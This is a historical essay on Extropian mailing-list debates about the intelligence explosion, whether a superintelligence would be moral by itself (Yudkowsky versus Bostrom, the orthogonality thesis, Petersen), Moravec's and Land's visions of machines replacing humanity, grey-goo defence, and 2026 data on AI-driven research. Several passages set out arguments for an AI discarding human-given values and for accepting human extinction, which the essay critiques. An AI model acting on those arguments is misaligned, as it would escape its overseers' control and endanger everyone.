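Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that much smarter machines would quickly follow. Human scientists already had human-level intelligence, he argued, and had not managed to raise it. One AI might think much faster than one person, but a community of people could get the same effect by dividing up the thinking. A fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and to change the world it would need money and cooperation from slow-moving organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before anyone saw much gain in productivity. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity",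 spread over years, decades or even centuries.

Hanson argued that self-improvement need not speed itself up, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. He was responding to a scenario in which an engineer's task is to make itself 1% smarter. If the task stays equally hard while the engineer gets smarter, each round takes less time and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. In practice, further improvements tend to get harder. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and later years of schooling add less. Average IQ scores had risen for a century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers much more capable, but Moore's law had not sped up, because chips had become harder to design. In terms of the table above, Hanson thought that *r* was large enough to use up the gains. He added that cheaper thinking makes the economy bigger once, but need not make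 it grow faster afterwards.

Alexander Chislenko, another Extropian, objected that forecasters had extrapolated population until its growth slowed, and then energy use until that slowed too. Next they extrapolated expansion into space, he said, but they switched to computer memory and speed before that curve had time to slow. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

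Yudkowsky replied in *Singularity Analysis* (1998) that processors hardly matter in the short run, because the AI has to use the computers it already has. It improves by rewriting its own program. He described the process with three quantities: power (the available hardware), efficiency (how well the program uses it) and intelligence. More efficiency gives more intelligence, and a more intelligent program can make its own code more efficient. If each gain produces a further gain of at least the same size, the AI has reached what he called the "Transcend Point" and keeps improving. If the gains shrink, it has hit a bottleneck.

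The total gain from self-improvement depends on the size of each gain relative to the one before it. If every gain in intelligence leads to another half as large, the total is twice the first gain. If each is nine-tenths as large as the last, the total is ten times the first, and if the ratio is one or more, the total has no limit. An AI can therefore keep improving itself indefinitely without getting very far. No one in 1998 had measured this ratio for any program.

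Yudkowsky's one historical example was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. It could modify its own rules but could not program itself to work in new fields, and it stalled. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI would stall at the same point, below human level, until it understood the overall design of its own code, and would then quickly surpass human intelligence. He argued that a human-level AI would already be much more than a human because it could combine human judgment with a computer's speed. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov wondering where to put his queen and "blinking out" for a fraction of a second while the chess computer Deep Blue checked a million moves for him.

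Yudkowsky saw a stronger argument for More's position than the one More had made. All people have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that minds in general get stuck at that level. He answered that evolution had wired the human brain and that people can't rewire their own, so human limits are weak evidence about a mind that can rewire itself. This adequately answers More's point about human scientists but not Hanson's, because an AI that is free to rewrite its code could still run out of easy improvements.

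He also thought the hardware could speed progress up or hold it back. If programmers needed 100 times the brain's computing power to get a clumsy AI working, the AI would make a huge jump once it learned to use that power efficiently. If they needed only a tenth of the brain's power, it might stay at human level for years, though he thought about ten at most. He repeated several times that More could be right, and he called his claim about the last bottleneck "just a guess". In Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the key issue has become "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which is Hanson's question under another name.

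Whether computer chess supports Hanson depends on how progress is measured, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, shows that the best programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. Measured by ratings, the returns look poor, which favours Hanson. But chess ratings are logarithmic, with every extra 100 points multiplying the odds of winning by about 1.8, so a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in the odds.

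### Measurements from 2026

Machines now do a good deal of AI research, so some of this can be measured. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October 2026 that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents.

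This is the first half of Good's loop, and it is happening, but how much it speeds up research is less clear. If agents did half of the work instantly, research would go only twice as fast, because people would still have to do the other half. For a tenfold speed-up, agents would need to do 90%. OpenAI had also reported in September that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since early 2025. But The Rundown AI pointed out that the company's supply of computing power had grown too, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to step in. That fits More's expectation that even very fast minds would need the cooperation of slower ones.

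Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's record of this loss, measured on a sample of the company's own code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then analysed the 13 released models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

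If Good's argument is right, progress should speed up as agents take over research work, but a backlog of delayed improvements could produce a speed-up at the same time. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, human researchers solved an old problem and then had plenty of unused computing power with which to apply the solution. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likewise reads the data as showing almost no progress in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, although the sample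 of code was small.

Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) stressed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Broader indices of model capabilities show no matching break in 2026. METR's researchers have suggested that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

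Those indices had sped up earlier. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, dates the change to April 2024, after which the best scores on the group's own index rose almost twice as fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* traces the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented these models when AI agents could do very little research, so progress can speed up sharply without the loop.

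If a backlog explains the change, the loss should go back to falling slowly once the backlog runs out. If the loop explains it, the loss should fall faster and faster as the agents improve, unless each further gain takes so much more work that it cancels out their speed. METR fits a single straight line to all the data since February, and nine months of data is too little to show whether the trend will steepen or flatten.

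## Why some expected a superintelligence to be moral

The argument that a machine could improve itself quickly left open whether anyone should want it to. Good had said that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile, and Vinge thought such a machine might cause human extinction. Yudkowsky still wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, because he believed that a mind far smarter than any human would work out what is right and then do it. In his view, its builders would not have to solve ethics first, and the main danger was that something else would destroy humanity before they finished.

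### The argument of December 1996

Yudkowsky gave his reasons during a quarrel on the list, after other members complained that talk of the Singularity was turning into worship. On 2 December 1996 he replied that people had to solve some problems before the Singularity, such as artificial intelligence and nanotechnology, and could leave the rest to the Powers. He counted whether the Powers would be ethical among the problems that could wait, and for the time being his answer was "of course".

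A day later Yudkowsky explained why. His argument ran roughly like this:

1. Minds act on goals, and most goals serve other goals. Someone crosses the room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch.
2. It pays to question goals. If there is a tissue within reach, crossing the room is pointless.
3. In people, the chain of reasons ends in something that evolution or upbringing put there, and nothing justifies that.
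4. A mind that questions all its goals will therefore look for one that justifies itself. Yudkowsky called this the Meaning of Life and compared it to the First Cause, the thing that causes everything else and has no cause of its own.
5. Such a goal would hold for every mind, whoever happened to discover it.
6. A mind that has not found it yet can adopt the goal of finding it, by way of the Singularity. This was the "Interim Meaning of Life", and he thought a Power could reason its way to it as easily as he had.

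He concluded that if human lives have objective meaning, the Powers will know it and act accordingly. If they don't, then "ethically speaking" he did not care whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms. He believed that lives do have meaning, and said his reasons were partly unpublished.

He mentioned in half a sentence that all this depended on whether the Meaning of Life could override the goals a machine started with. He therefore warned against anything like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people, because built-in rules might get in the way of the right goal. This condition is the weakest part of the argument, because a mind needs something to judge a goal by before it can question it. The person with the itch can see that crossing the room is pointless because they can judge it by whether it helps with the itch. When a mind reaches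 its last goal, it has nothing left to judge that goal by, so it may just keep it.

One correspondent objected that "self-justifying" was an empty term, since justification is a relation between two different things. Yudkowsky answered that reference is also a relation, yet some sentences refer to themselves. This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that anything is self-justifying. His only example was the reason why anything exists at all, which nobody knows.

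### Why a meaningless world seemed to cancel out

Yudkowsky used expected utility to deal with the possibility that there is no Meaning of Life to find. This standard method of choosing under uncertainty weights the value of each possible result by its probability. In his 2008 essay *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he reconstructed the reasoning of his younger self, whom he called "Eliezer1997", and warned that he was relying on memory because rereading his old work was too painful. His memory was accurate on this point, as he had posted the same argument to the list in February 1999, in a half-formal notation meant for an AI.

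Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning, and let V(*a*) be the value of an action *a* if it does. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero. Then:

expected value of *a* = *p* × V(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The action with the highest V(*a*) is the best choice whether *p* is 99% or 0.01%. So everyone can act as if life has meaning, even without knowing what that meaning is. Philosophers had argued about the meaning of life for 2,500 years without agreeing, so the question was probably too hard for humans. The best way to answer it was to build something smarter.

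In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky wrote that if the machine became certain that all goals were worthless, it would go quiet and do nothing. He gave this a "moderate probability" but did not worry about it, because that case also cancelled out.

The arithmetic is valid, but it doesn't depend on the meaningless world being worth zero. If every outcome in that world is worth 100 instead, each action gains the same (1 − *p*) × 100, and the difference between two actions *a* and *b* is still *p* × (V(*a*) − V(*b*)). Yudkowsky pointed this out in 2008. A world where everything is equally wonderful doesn't affect the choice any more than a worthless one does, because in both cases it makes no difference what anyone does. Utility only measures how outcomes compare, but he had been thinking of it as a substance that they contain.

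This mistake mattered because it made "life has no objective meaning" look like the same thing as "all outcomes are equal". People who see no purpose in the universe still prefer living to dying. There are at least four cases to consider, and only one of them cancels:

| Case | Are all outcomes equal? | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing matters at all | Yes | None |
| There is an objective morality, and every sufficiently intelligent mind obeys it | No | Favours speed |
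| There is an objective morality, but a mind can know it and ignore it | No | Favours care over the machine's values |
| Value depends on what people care about | No | Favours care over the machine's values |

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that nothing matters, a 10% chance that there is a morality every intelligent mind obeys, and a 60% chance that one of the other two cases is true. If haste has a value of 1 where the machine is sure to be moral and −10 in the other two cases, its expected value is 0.1 × 1 − 0.6 × 10, or −5.9. As Yudkowsky said, the chance that nothing matters doesn't affect the result, but he had left out the 60%, which makes the result negative.

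He had dismissed his opponents in the same way. According to the 2008 reconstruction, it did not occur to him that a superintelligence might do something wrong, so he took anyone who said it would wipe out humanity to mean either that this would be right or that nothing is right.

Alejandro Dubrovsky came close to saying so on the list in December 1998, when he asked how Yudkowsky could know that the unknown value was positive, since finding the meaning of life might turn out to be bad. Yudkowsky replied that it was good for a superintelligence to find out either way "and act on it", which again assumes it would act on what it found. Dubrovsky also suggested that morality might have several right answers, depending on who is asking. Yudkowsky conceded that this was possible, but did not think any version of it was plausible enough to count much against the Singularity. His fallback was that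 if there was no objective morality, he could do whatever he wanted, and he wanted to behave as if there was one. That might excuse his own choices, but the other six billion people would be just as free to want something else, including their own survival.

Yudkowsky wrote in a confident tone, but when Hal Finney asked him whether objective morality really existed, he replied that the only honest answer was "I don't know".

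### "Singularity, Breaker of Dreams"

In 1996 Yudkowsky had assumed that if the Powers were ethical, he would survive and become one. By September 1998 he no longer assumed this. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but thought they might take people apart for their atoms if "simple efficiency" required it. "Is it so horrible", he asked, "if humanity dies giving birth to something greater"? He was willing to accept a painful death for himself, for those he loved and for the whole human race.

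He argued that all earlier generations had died, and that humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years. In his view, some generation would eventually have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, so there was no point in putting it off. This does not follow, because another fifty years of work might improve the odds for the generation that chooses. The deaths of earlier generations also differ from extinction, because their children lived on.

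Yudkowsky also counted it in his philosophy's favour that it contradicted his wishes, which he thought showed he was not rationalizing. But an unpleasant belief can still be false, and by then almost no evidence could have changed this one. He wrote that his commitment hardly changed as the probabilities of the dark outcomes varied between 0% and 90%, and he meant this as a sign of calm. His steadiness follows directly from the cancelling argument, which counts only the worlds where a superintelligence would find the right answer and act on it.

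Yudkowsky was willing to lose humanity partly because he distrusted human desires. On 2 December 1998, he told another member that anyone who put survival first was embracing "genetic puppet strings" (Yudkowsky, 1998). In his view, evolution had installed the wish to live to serve its own purposes. He compared having the wrong goal to having a hallucination, and said he wanted "the real answers, not evolution's trick questions".

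For the same reason, Yudkowsky wanted programmers to keep their own values out of the machine. His "Prime Directive of AI" was never to let arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals into it. The novelist Damien Broderick asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky admitted that the rule might be impossible to keep and offered a blunter version: no coercions, no lies, triple-check the reasoning about goals, tell the AI that it can make mistakes, and otherwise "let the AI make up its own bloody mind". In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he told newcomers that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors".

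### The exchange with Bostrom

The best criticism came on 4 December 1998 from Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, who rejected the premise that nobody knows what is right. He argued that probably everyone on the list knew that torturing innocent people for a small amount of fun is wrong, and that people who know a few moral truths can use them to decide when and how to build a superintelligence. He felt "pretty sure" that it would be right to postpone the Singularity by a year if that would dramatically improve everyone's chances of surviving it.

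Yudkowsky answered the same day that he would cheerfully shoot such a torturer, but could say only with at least 90% probability that the torture was not right. He added that if survival really was the moral thing, the superintelligences would ensure it without human help. If they weren't bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out "short of trying it".

In the same message he wrote that he did not care when the Singularity happened, as long as it was within the next thousand years or so. Fifteen billion years had already passed, and he thought a better chance of success mattered far more than an earlier date. He was in a hurry only because he thought humanity grew more likely to destroy itself the longer it waited. His haste therefore depended on the belief that preparation could not make a superintelligence more moral. Without that belief, he would have had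 reason to wait if preparation improved the odds by more than the delay worsened them.

Bostrom denied that intelligence alone would make a machine moral. Some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he did not see why wickedness should become impossible above some level of intelligence. A superintelligence should be able to recognize good and bad, but whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on how moral it was to begin with. He therefore argued that people should build strong moral drives into it and link them to a moral system that places great value on human survival. He was rejecting what philosophers call motivational internalism, the view that anyone who truly judges an act to be right is thereby moved to do it. Many people sincerely believe they ought to give more to charity and don't, which is some evidence against this view. A machine might predict perfectly which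 acts people would call wrong and use the knowledge only to avoid getting caught.

Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer" in his reply of 6 December, and Bostrom (1998) responded the next day. They argued over six points.

Yudkowsky asked what would happen if people got the values wrong, or if two of the values conflicted. He suggested that the machine might try to remove the source of the conflict. Bostrom admitted that if people made a mistake, "possibly we're fucked", but he expected a superintelligence to understand how they had meant their moral terms to apply. He thought the hard part was making it want to follow them.

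**Outcomes worse than death.** Yudkowsky asked Bostrom to define "human". He warned that if the definition were too rigid, a machine devoted to human survival might keep people alive and screaming for billions of years, forbidding them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. He would prefer a quick death. Bostrom thought the risk was slim and suggested a safeguard clause that would let humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision. The clause has the same problem of definition, because it helps only if the machine interprets "democratic decision" correctly.

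Small errors in a machine's original values would either cancel out as it grew smarter, in which case it would reach the right answers anyway, or build on one another, in which case nobody could say where its values would drift. Yudkowsky estimated that, if the alternative was extermination, built-in values had a 1% chance of leading to paradise. He divided that by another hundred because people would then have to accept the same controls on their own minds or give up enhancing them. He gave no basis for either number.

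Yudkowsky compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop and that would run over anyone who tried to slow it down. Bostrom proposed climbing aboard early, while the truck was still moving slowly, and getting into the driver's seat.

Bostrom accepted "sooner is better" as a rule of thumb but wanted as many precautions as there was time for. Yudkowsky replied that delay always made things worse, though how much worse varied. He asked whether it could ever be better to be stupid than smart with the world at stake. Bostrom could have answered that this depends on whether the smart party is on your side.

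**Favouring humans.** Bostrom wanted the machines to be kind to people whether or not morality required it. Yudkowsky called this as immoral as torturing little children to death, and more certainly evil, though he had argued two days earlier that neither of them knew what morality was. Bostrom refused to engineer "our own martyrdom". He argued that the universe had enough resources to spare some for inefficient humans, and that doing so was good moral insurance in case human life turned out to have great value after all.

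Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom reasoned from uncertainty about what is valuable, but in his insurance argument against Yudkowsky he compared the losses from being wrong in each direction. Keeping humans alive wastes a tiny share of the universe if they don't matter, and killing them is an enormous loss if they do. He did not have to assume any particular theory of ethics. In a message to Dubrovsky a few days later, on 11 December, he said he was not claiming that ethics has objective truths.

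Another member, Dan Fabulich, independently reached a similar objection. He argued that a superintelligence would have its own "trajectory", meaning the values it started with and whatever followed from them. It could judge a rule for changing those values only by the values it already had, so he saw no reason why it should move to the correct trajectory merely because it was clever. Yudkowsky had left room for this objection by writing that no experiment can test the value of a choice. That also weakens the comparison Yudkowsky had made for Bostrom between trusting human morality and believing that the Earth is flat, because people corrected the belief in a flat Earth by observation.

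### The worries that outlasted the conclusion

Yudkowsky later rejected the idea that a superintelligence would automatically be moral, but he kept worrying about badly specified values. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he warned that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He had made the same objection to Bostrom about defining "human". In 1998 he thought this difficulty was a reason to give an AI no values. Once he stopped expecting the AI to find the right values by itself, he decided the problem should be worked on before building anything.

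Yudkowsky also worried that a machine's goals might not survive when it redesigned itself. *Comparative AI disasters* (Yudkowsky, 1999) imagines one AI built by Bostrom and one built by Yudkowsky. Bostrom's AI starts with the goal of maximizing joy and no reason for it, while Yudkowsky's starts with a chain of reasoning that leads to much the same behaviour. They make the same choices at first, but then each rewrites the part of itself that handles goals. Bostrom's AI might decide that its unexplained goal is an error in the old design and drop it, whereas Yudkowsky's could rebuild the goal from the reasons stored throughout the system.

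He had realized only that day that he was wrong about how his own design would handle goals, which somewhat supports his concern. But the example also undermines his claim to have kept human guesses out, because he had set up his AI to assume that pleasure is probably good and pain is probably bad. Without some such assumption, the AI would have had no reason to prefer joy.

Two days earlier, Bostrom had asked Yudkowsky what harm there would be in starting superintelligences off with respect for human rights, if they are free to change their values and will discover an objective morality should there be one. It seems better to include these starting values, because they would do no damage if intelligence brings morality, since the machine would correct them, and they may be all that protects anyone if it doesn't. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with this as a rational outcome of the debate,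 though he would be happier if Bostrom got the result he wanted by giving the machine knowledge and reasons. He feared that a conflict between built-in goals and reasoned ones could drive the machine insane. He also wanted it to be very cautious about altering its own goals, since failure there would mean "unbounded catastrophe".

In March 1999 Yudkowsky announced that his goal system no longer depended on objective morality. The AI would assume that one option in any choice was "most correct", and readers could add "to the AI". This made the design easier to defend but removed the reason for thinking it safe, because what is most correct to the AI may be terrible for everyone else.

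### Moravec's children and Land's meltdown

Others accepted that machines would replace humanity without expecting the machines to discover moral truth. In *Mind Children*, Moravec foresaw a future in which the human race is "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He was cheerful about this because he thought of the robots as family. Elon University's *Superhumanism*, which contains extracts from a magazine profile of him, includes his remark that robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. He added that robots were much more likely than biological children to bring their parents back to life.

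In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), Moravec expected robots to overtake people in about fifty years. At least at first, he wanted them to obey human law rather than decide for themselves, even after they had overtaken people. Fully automated companies would do all the work, and taxes on them would pay everyone a pension from birth. Only people would vote. Programmers would build all of corporate law into each company's character, including human rights and limits on monopoly, so that it would have no wish to cheat. Law-abiding companies would act together against any that went wrong. This plan is much closer to Bostrom's moral drives than to Yudkowsky's Prime Directive.

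Moravec did not think these controls would last. In *Superhumanism*, the 1995 *Wired* profile, Platt pressed him on whether robot companies would look for loopholes. Moravec agreed that the system was unstable and that everything depended on how people designed it. If a company with a research station in space went bankrupt, its robots would have no owner and would become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". They would then compete for matter and sunlight and evolve quickly. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told Platt that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

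The comparison with children fails here. Children resemble their parents because they share their genes and grow up in their homes, but robots fighting over the asteroids would keep only the human traits that helped them win, much like the settlers in Hanson's model of the race for the stars. Moravec may have been content with such descendants, but he gave no reason to expect them to be kind to their ancestors.

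The philosopher Nick Land was part of a separate circle at the University of Warwick in England, where he gave his talk "Meltdown" in the spring of 1994, according to RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). The text reads more like cyberpunk fiction than philosophy. In it, markets come to manufacture intelligence, technology and capital speed each other up, and a "technocapital singularity" dissolves governments, identities and finally the human species. Land calls human beings a "drag" on the process and writes that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

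Land had read some of the same books as the Extropians and quoted Drexler on arranging atoms. He also shared Yudkowsky's contempt for Asimov's laws, which he pictured as chains on an enslaved AI that would have to be cunning from the start. But he did not expect the AI to be good. He drew on the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who had suggested in 1972 that the revolutionary path might be to push the market further and "accelerate the process". Bostrom's objection doesn't apply to Land, who never claimed that intelligence brings morality. But Land also gave no reason why anyone who cares about people should want what he described. According to d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, technology billionaires and far-right thinkers later took up his vision.

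### Can intelligence bring morality by itself?

Bostrom eventually developed his side of the argument into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (*The Superintelligent Will*, 2012). The opposing view has a long history. Immanuel Kant, and more recently Christine Korsgaard, argued that anyone who acts consistently on reasons is already committed to morality. The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied that a perfectly consistent Caligula could devote himself to maximizing suffering.

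In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) played devil's advocate and tried to give a better argument for expecting a superintelligence to be moral. He imagines a machine told to maximize the number of paperclips. Nobody can write out that goal in full, including whether staples count, or clips too small to hold any paper. The machine has to work out such details, so it has to learn what its final goal is. This is puzzling, because learning requires a standard of success, and any such standard seems to be the real final goal. Petersen's solution is that a mind can seek coherence, adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together, without treating any of them as fixed.

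Next he argues that a coherent mind must respect its own future goals. He borrows the case of Hortense, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic, knowing that on the day she will be horrified and cancel. To make sure the surgery went ahead, she would have to hire thugs to drag her there. She looks more like two people with conflicting goals than one rational person with odd tastes.

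The lines between persons are even harder to draw for software, because a program can copy itself, merge memories or build a successor. The paperclip machine will see no deep difference between its future self and a descendant that carries on its goals. It will also see that it is related to its designers as such a descendant is to it, so their intentions bear on what its own goal is. They wanted paperclips that people could use, which requires that there be people. The designers' goals are continuous with those of others, and a mind that tries to make everyone's goals fit together is doing something very like ethics.

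The weak step in the argument is the move from what the designers intended to what the machine would want. An agent need not adopt the purposes for which it was given a goal. Evolution gave people sexual desire because it leads to children, yet people who understand this still use contraception. The designers' intentions would guide the machine only if it already wanted to do what they had meant, and in that case someone would have given it that value, as Bostrom proposed. Petersen also concedes that a machine might not need to learn a simple goal. If engineers specified a paperclip down to its alloy and dimensions, a machine might pursue that goal as given, and "we would still be in serious trouble".

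Although he is one of the best defenders of the idea that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, he put the chance of this at about 30%. His summary has six steps, so if they were independent, that figure would require about 82% confidence in each. The estimate is generous to Yudkowsky's old premise but far too low to justify haste, since even ending all death a year sooner would not be worth an extra 1% risk of killing everyone.

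The AI models of 2026 do not settle whether a superintelligence would be moral. They can discuss moral theories and usually recognize what people would object to in an unfamiliar situation, which supports Bostrom's view that understanding morality comes with intelligence. Their good behaviour is poor evidence that intelligence also leads to acting morally, because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing and their developers then trained them to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Developers could train an equally capable model to comply with those requests. When models behave badly, it counts against the idea that fairly high intelligence is enough, but Yudkowsky made his claim about minds far above the human level, and a defender can always reply that present models are not intelligent enough. A direct test would require a superintelligence to which nobody had given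 human values, and if Bostrom is right, people might not survive the test.

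## Nanotechnology as the first reason for alarm

Yudkowsky trusted a superintelligence to be moral, so he looked elsewhere for what might destroy humanity first. From 1997, the threat that worried him most was Drexler's molecular nanotechnology. This was his first serious worry about extinction, and it gave him another reason to hurry rather than slow down, because he wanted AI to arrive before nanoweapons.

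### Drexler's warning

Drexler had described the danger himself. The proposals in *Engines of Creation* (1986) depend on machines that can copy themselves, because a single molecular machine would take far too long to build anything large enough to see. Drexler imagined a machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours the population would have doubled 36 times and passed 68 billion. In less than two days, if the raw material held out, the copies would outweigh the Earth. This growth was supposed to make spacecraft cheap, but a machine that escaped could multiply just as fast.

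A paper in the archive of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, quotes his two examples. Artificial plants with leaves no better than solar cells could crowd out real plants and cover the land with inedible foliage. Tough artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The second became known as "grey goo". According to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, Drexler gave the idea only two paragraphs and a footnote, and magazines such as *Omni* spread it.

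Drexler worried at least as much about people who would deliberately use such machines to do harm. He did not want to halt the research, because he thought someone would continue it anyway. He wanted democracies to develop the technology first and build "active shields", defensive machines that would work like an immune system for the planet. Yudkowsky later reasoned similarly about AI, but he wanted careful people to build it first.

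### Could defence keep up with attack?

The Extropians argued about active shields in August 1997, in a thread called "Goo prophylaxis". Hal Finney expected a stalemate, with shifting war zones and stable regions between them, because grey goo would have to copy and protect itself like any other replicator, and its machinery would be as open to attack as whatever it was eating. Bostrom replied that people could design machines purely to destroy, and that Finney had assumed the first group with nanotechnology would not take over the world. Mark Grant mocked the takeover idea with invented messages from parallel universes, in which people in 1937 expected the first nuclear power to conquer the world, and people in 1337 expected the same of the first power with gunpowder.

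Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed. Gunpowder could not subdue an enemy within days. Nuclear weapons could, though nobody had used them that way. Unlike nuclear weapons, nanotechnology reproduces, so everyone could have it. Yudkowsky thought that with three or four nanotechnology powers, the world might be about as stable as it already was. But he wrote "We'd be doomed" of a world with more than a hundred, which would be as if each of them had a nuclear arsenal.

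In *Goo prophylaxis* (1997), Carl Feynman doubted that anyone could use nanotechnology to conquer the world by surprise. He pointed out that living cells are already a kind of nanotechnology, made of protein, which is about as strong as nylon. An army fighting diamond machines would be like a bear fighting a helicopter gunship. But a soft machine cannot assemble hard materials precisely, so engineers would have to work up through materials resembling Kevlar, quartz and sapphire, and each step would take thousands of "genius-years". Nobody could do this alone and in secret. By the time diamond weapons existed, the world would have had years of practice against weaker ones. This is a good objection to sudden conquest, but it leaves open who would win once everybody had diamond weapons.

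Anders Sandberg thought defenders could stop gray goo, a swarm of self-replicating nanomachines. He imagined a city divided into compartments by diamond walls. Very fine tubes in the walls would hold molecules that broke if anything bored through. An infected compartment would turn itself into solid diamond, and factories would then release "antibodies", simple machines that stick to the attackers and clump them together. He thought the defenders could make antibodies faster than the goo could multiply, because the goo would also have to break in and protect itself.

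Yudkowsky answered that Sandberg was defending against an accident, which engineers could avoid by doing without self-copying machines. For example, ten machines could build an eleventh from plans broadcast to them. Bostrom likewise found accidental goo uninteresting, since designers could rule out mutation. Yudkowsky feared "black goo", designed as a weapon and used alongside every other weapon available. An attacker could set off detectors all over the city until their alarms were useless. It could also blast away one layer of wall, eat the debris and repeat until the city was the size of an apple core. The attacker could draw on the rest of the planet for material, while the city could use only its own.

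Yudkowsky conceded that a city with several layers of defence might survive a nuclear blast, that scattered spores would be easy to trap and burn, and that keeping matter inert is easier than keeping it active. He based his picture of the fighting partly on Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game in which one stray particle can wreck an elaborate structure, but he admitted that molecules are far more robust. Although both men were arguing from analogy, Yudkowsky's worry needed less support, because it required only that attack *might* win, on this planet and every other.

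Bostrom (1997), in *Goo prophylaxis*, summed up on 3 September with four points on which he thought the list nearly agreed:

1. If research continues, people will eventually develop nanotechnology.
2. An immune system would have to be global to work.
3. Without one, if everybody could make their own nanomachines, life on Earth would soon die out.
4. A nanotechnology power with no ethical scruples would gain by eliminating its rivals or preventing them from arising.

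The second and third points were awkward for people who distrusted central control. One member replied the same day that everyone making their own machines *was* the global immune system, and that the alternative was a central one, "and we don't want that, do we?" Finney disliked the fourth point's conclusion and suggested that, if ethics sums up long experience of what actions lead to, reasoning that recommends striking first must contain a mistake. Bostrom answered that traditional ethics had developed in circumstances very different from those of the first nanotechnology power.

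The argument resumed in early 1998 under the title "spears versus shields". By then Sandberg was asking whether any workable defence existed against a surprise attack with nuclear weapons or killer nanomachines. Wei Dai, another member, proposed armour made of cooperating nanomachines that would block heat and blast and repair radiation damage, along with nuclear detectors cheap enough to put on every street corner. Philip Witham agreed that no defence had ever held for ever, but pointed out that people had survived anyway.

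In March 2000, Billy Brown wrote that mature nanotechnology would favour the defence but that surviving until then "looks iffy". He expected early nanomachines to be used to attack and defend the human body, which is fragile and much harder to improve than a basic nanomachine is to build. If he was right, the optimists and the pessimists were describing different stages of the technology, and the danger was greatest before it matured.

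### An old plan with a new reason

In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that the nanotechnology debate was where he first noticed that all intelligent life from Earth might die out. Until then, he had thought that only individual lives were at stake. He did not reconsider his other conclusions. He still planned to go "full steam ahead on AI", but his reason was now to develop it before nanotechnology.

The list's archive supports this account, although Yudkowsky had already told people in November 1996, nine months before the debate, to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. But the remedy he offered in August 1997 was a "Directive of Evacuation", which meant moving everyone off the Earth into separate space colonies before anyone released nanotechnology. By September 1998 he was telling a member who posted as den Otter that the only choice left was between a Singularity and death in a nuclear or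 nanotechnological war.

Yudkowsky also grew more pessimistic about accidents and carelessness. In 1997 he had called grey goo overrated, but in January 1999 he predicted that well-meaning researchers would naively publish their work and that someone would then reduce the Earth to grey goo. Brown replied that people at Foresight took the danger seriously. Later that month Yudkowsky suggested that nanomachines might build fusion bombs without much uranium, in which case any shield would also have to withstand nuclear weapons.

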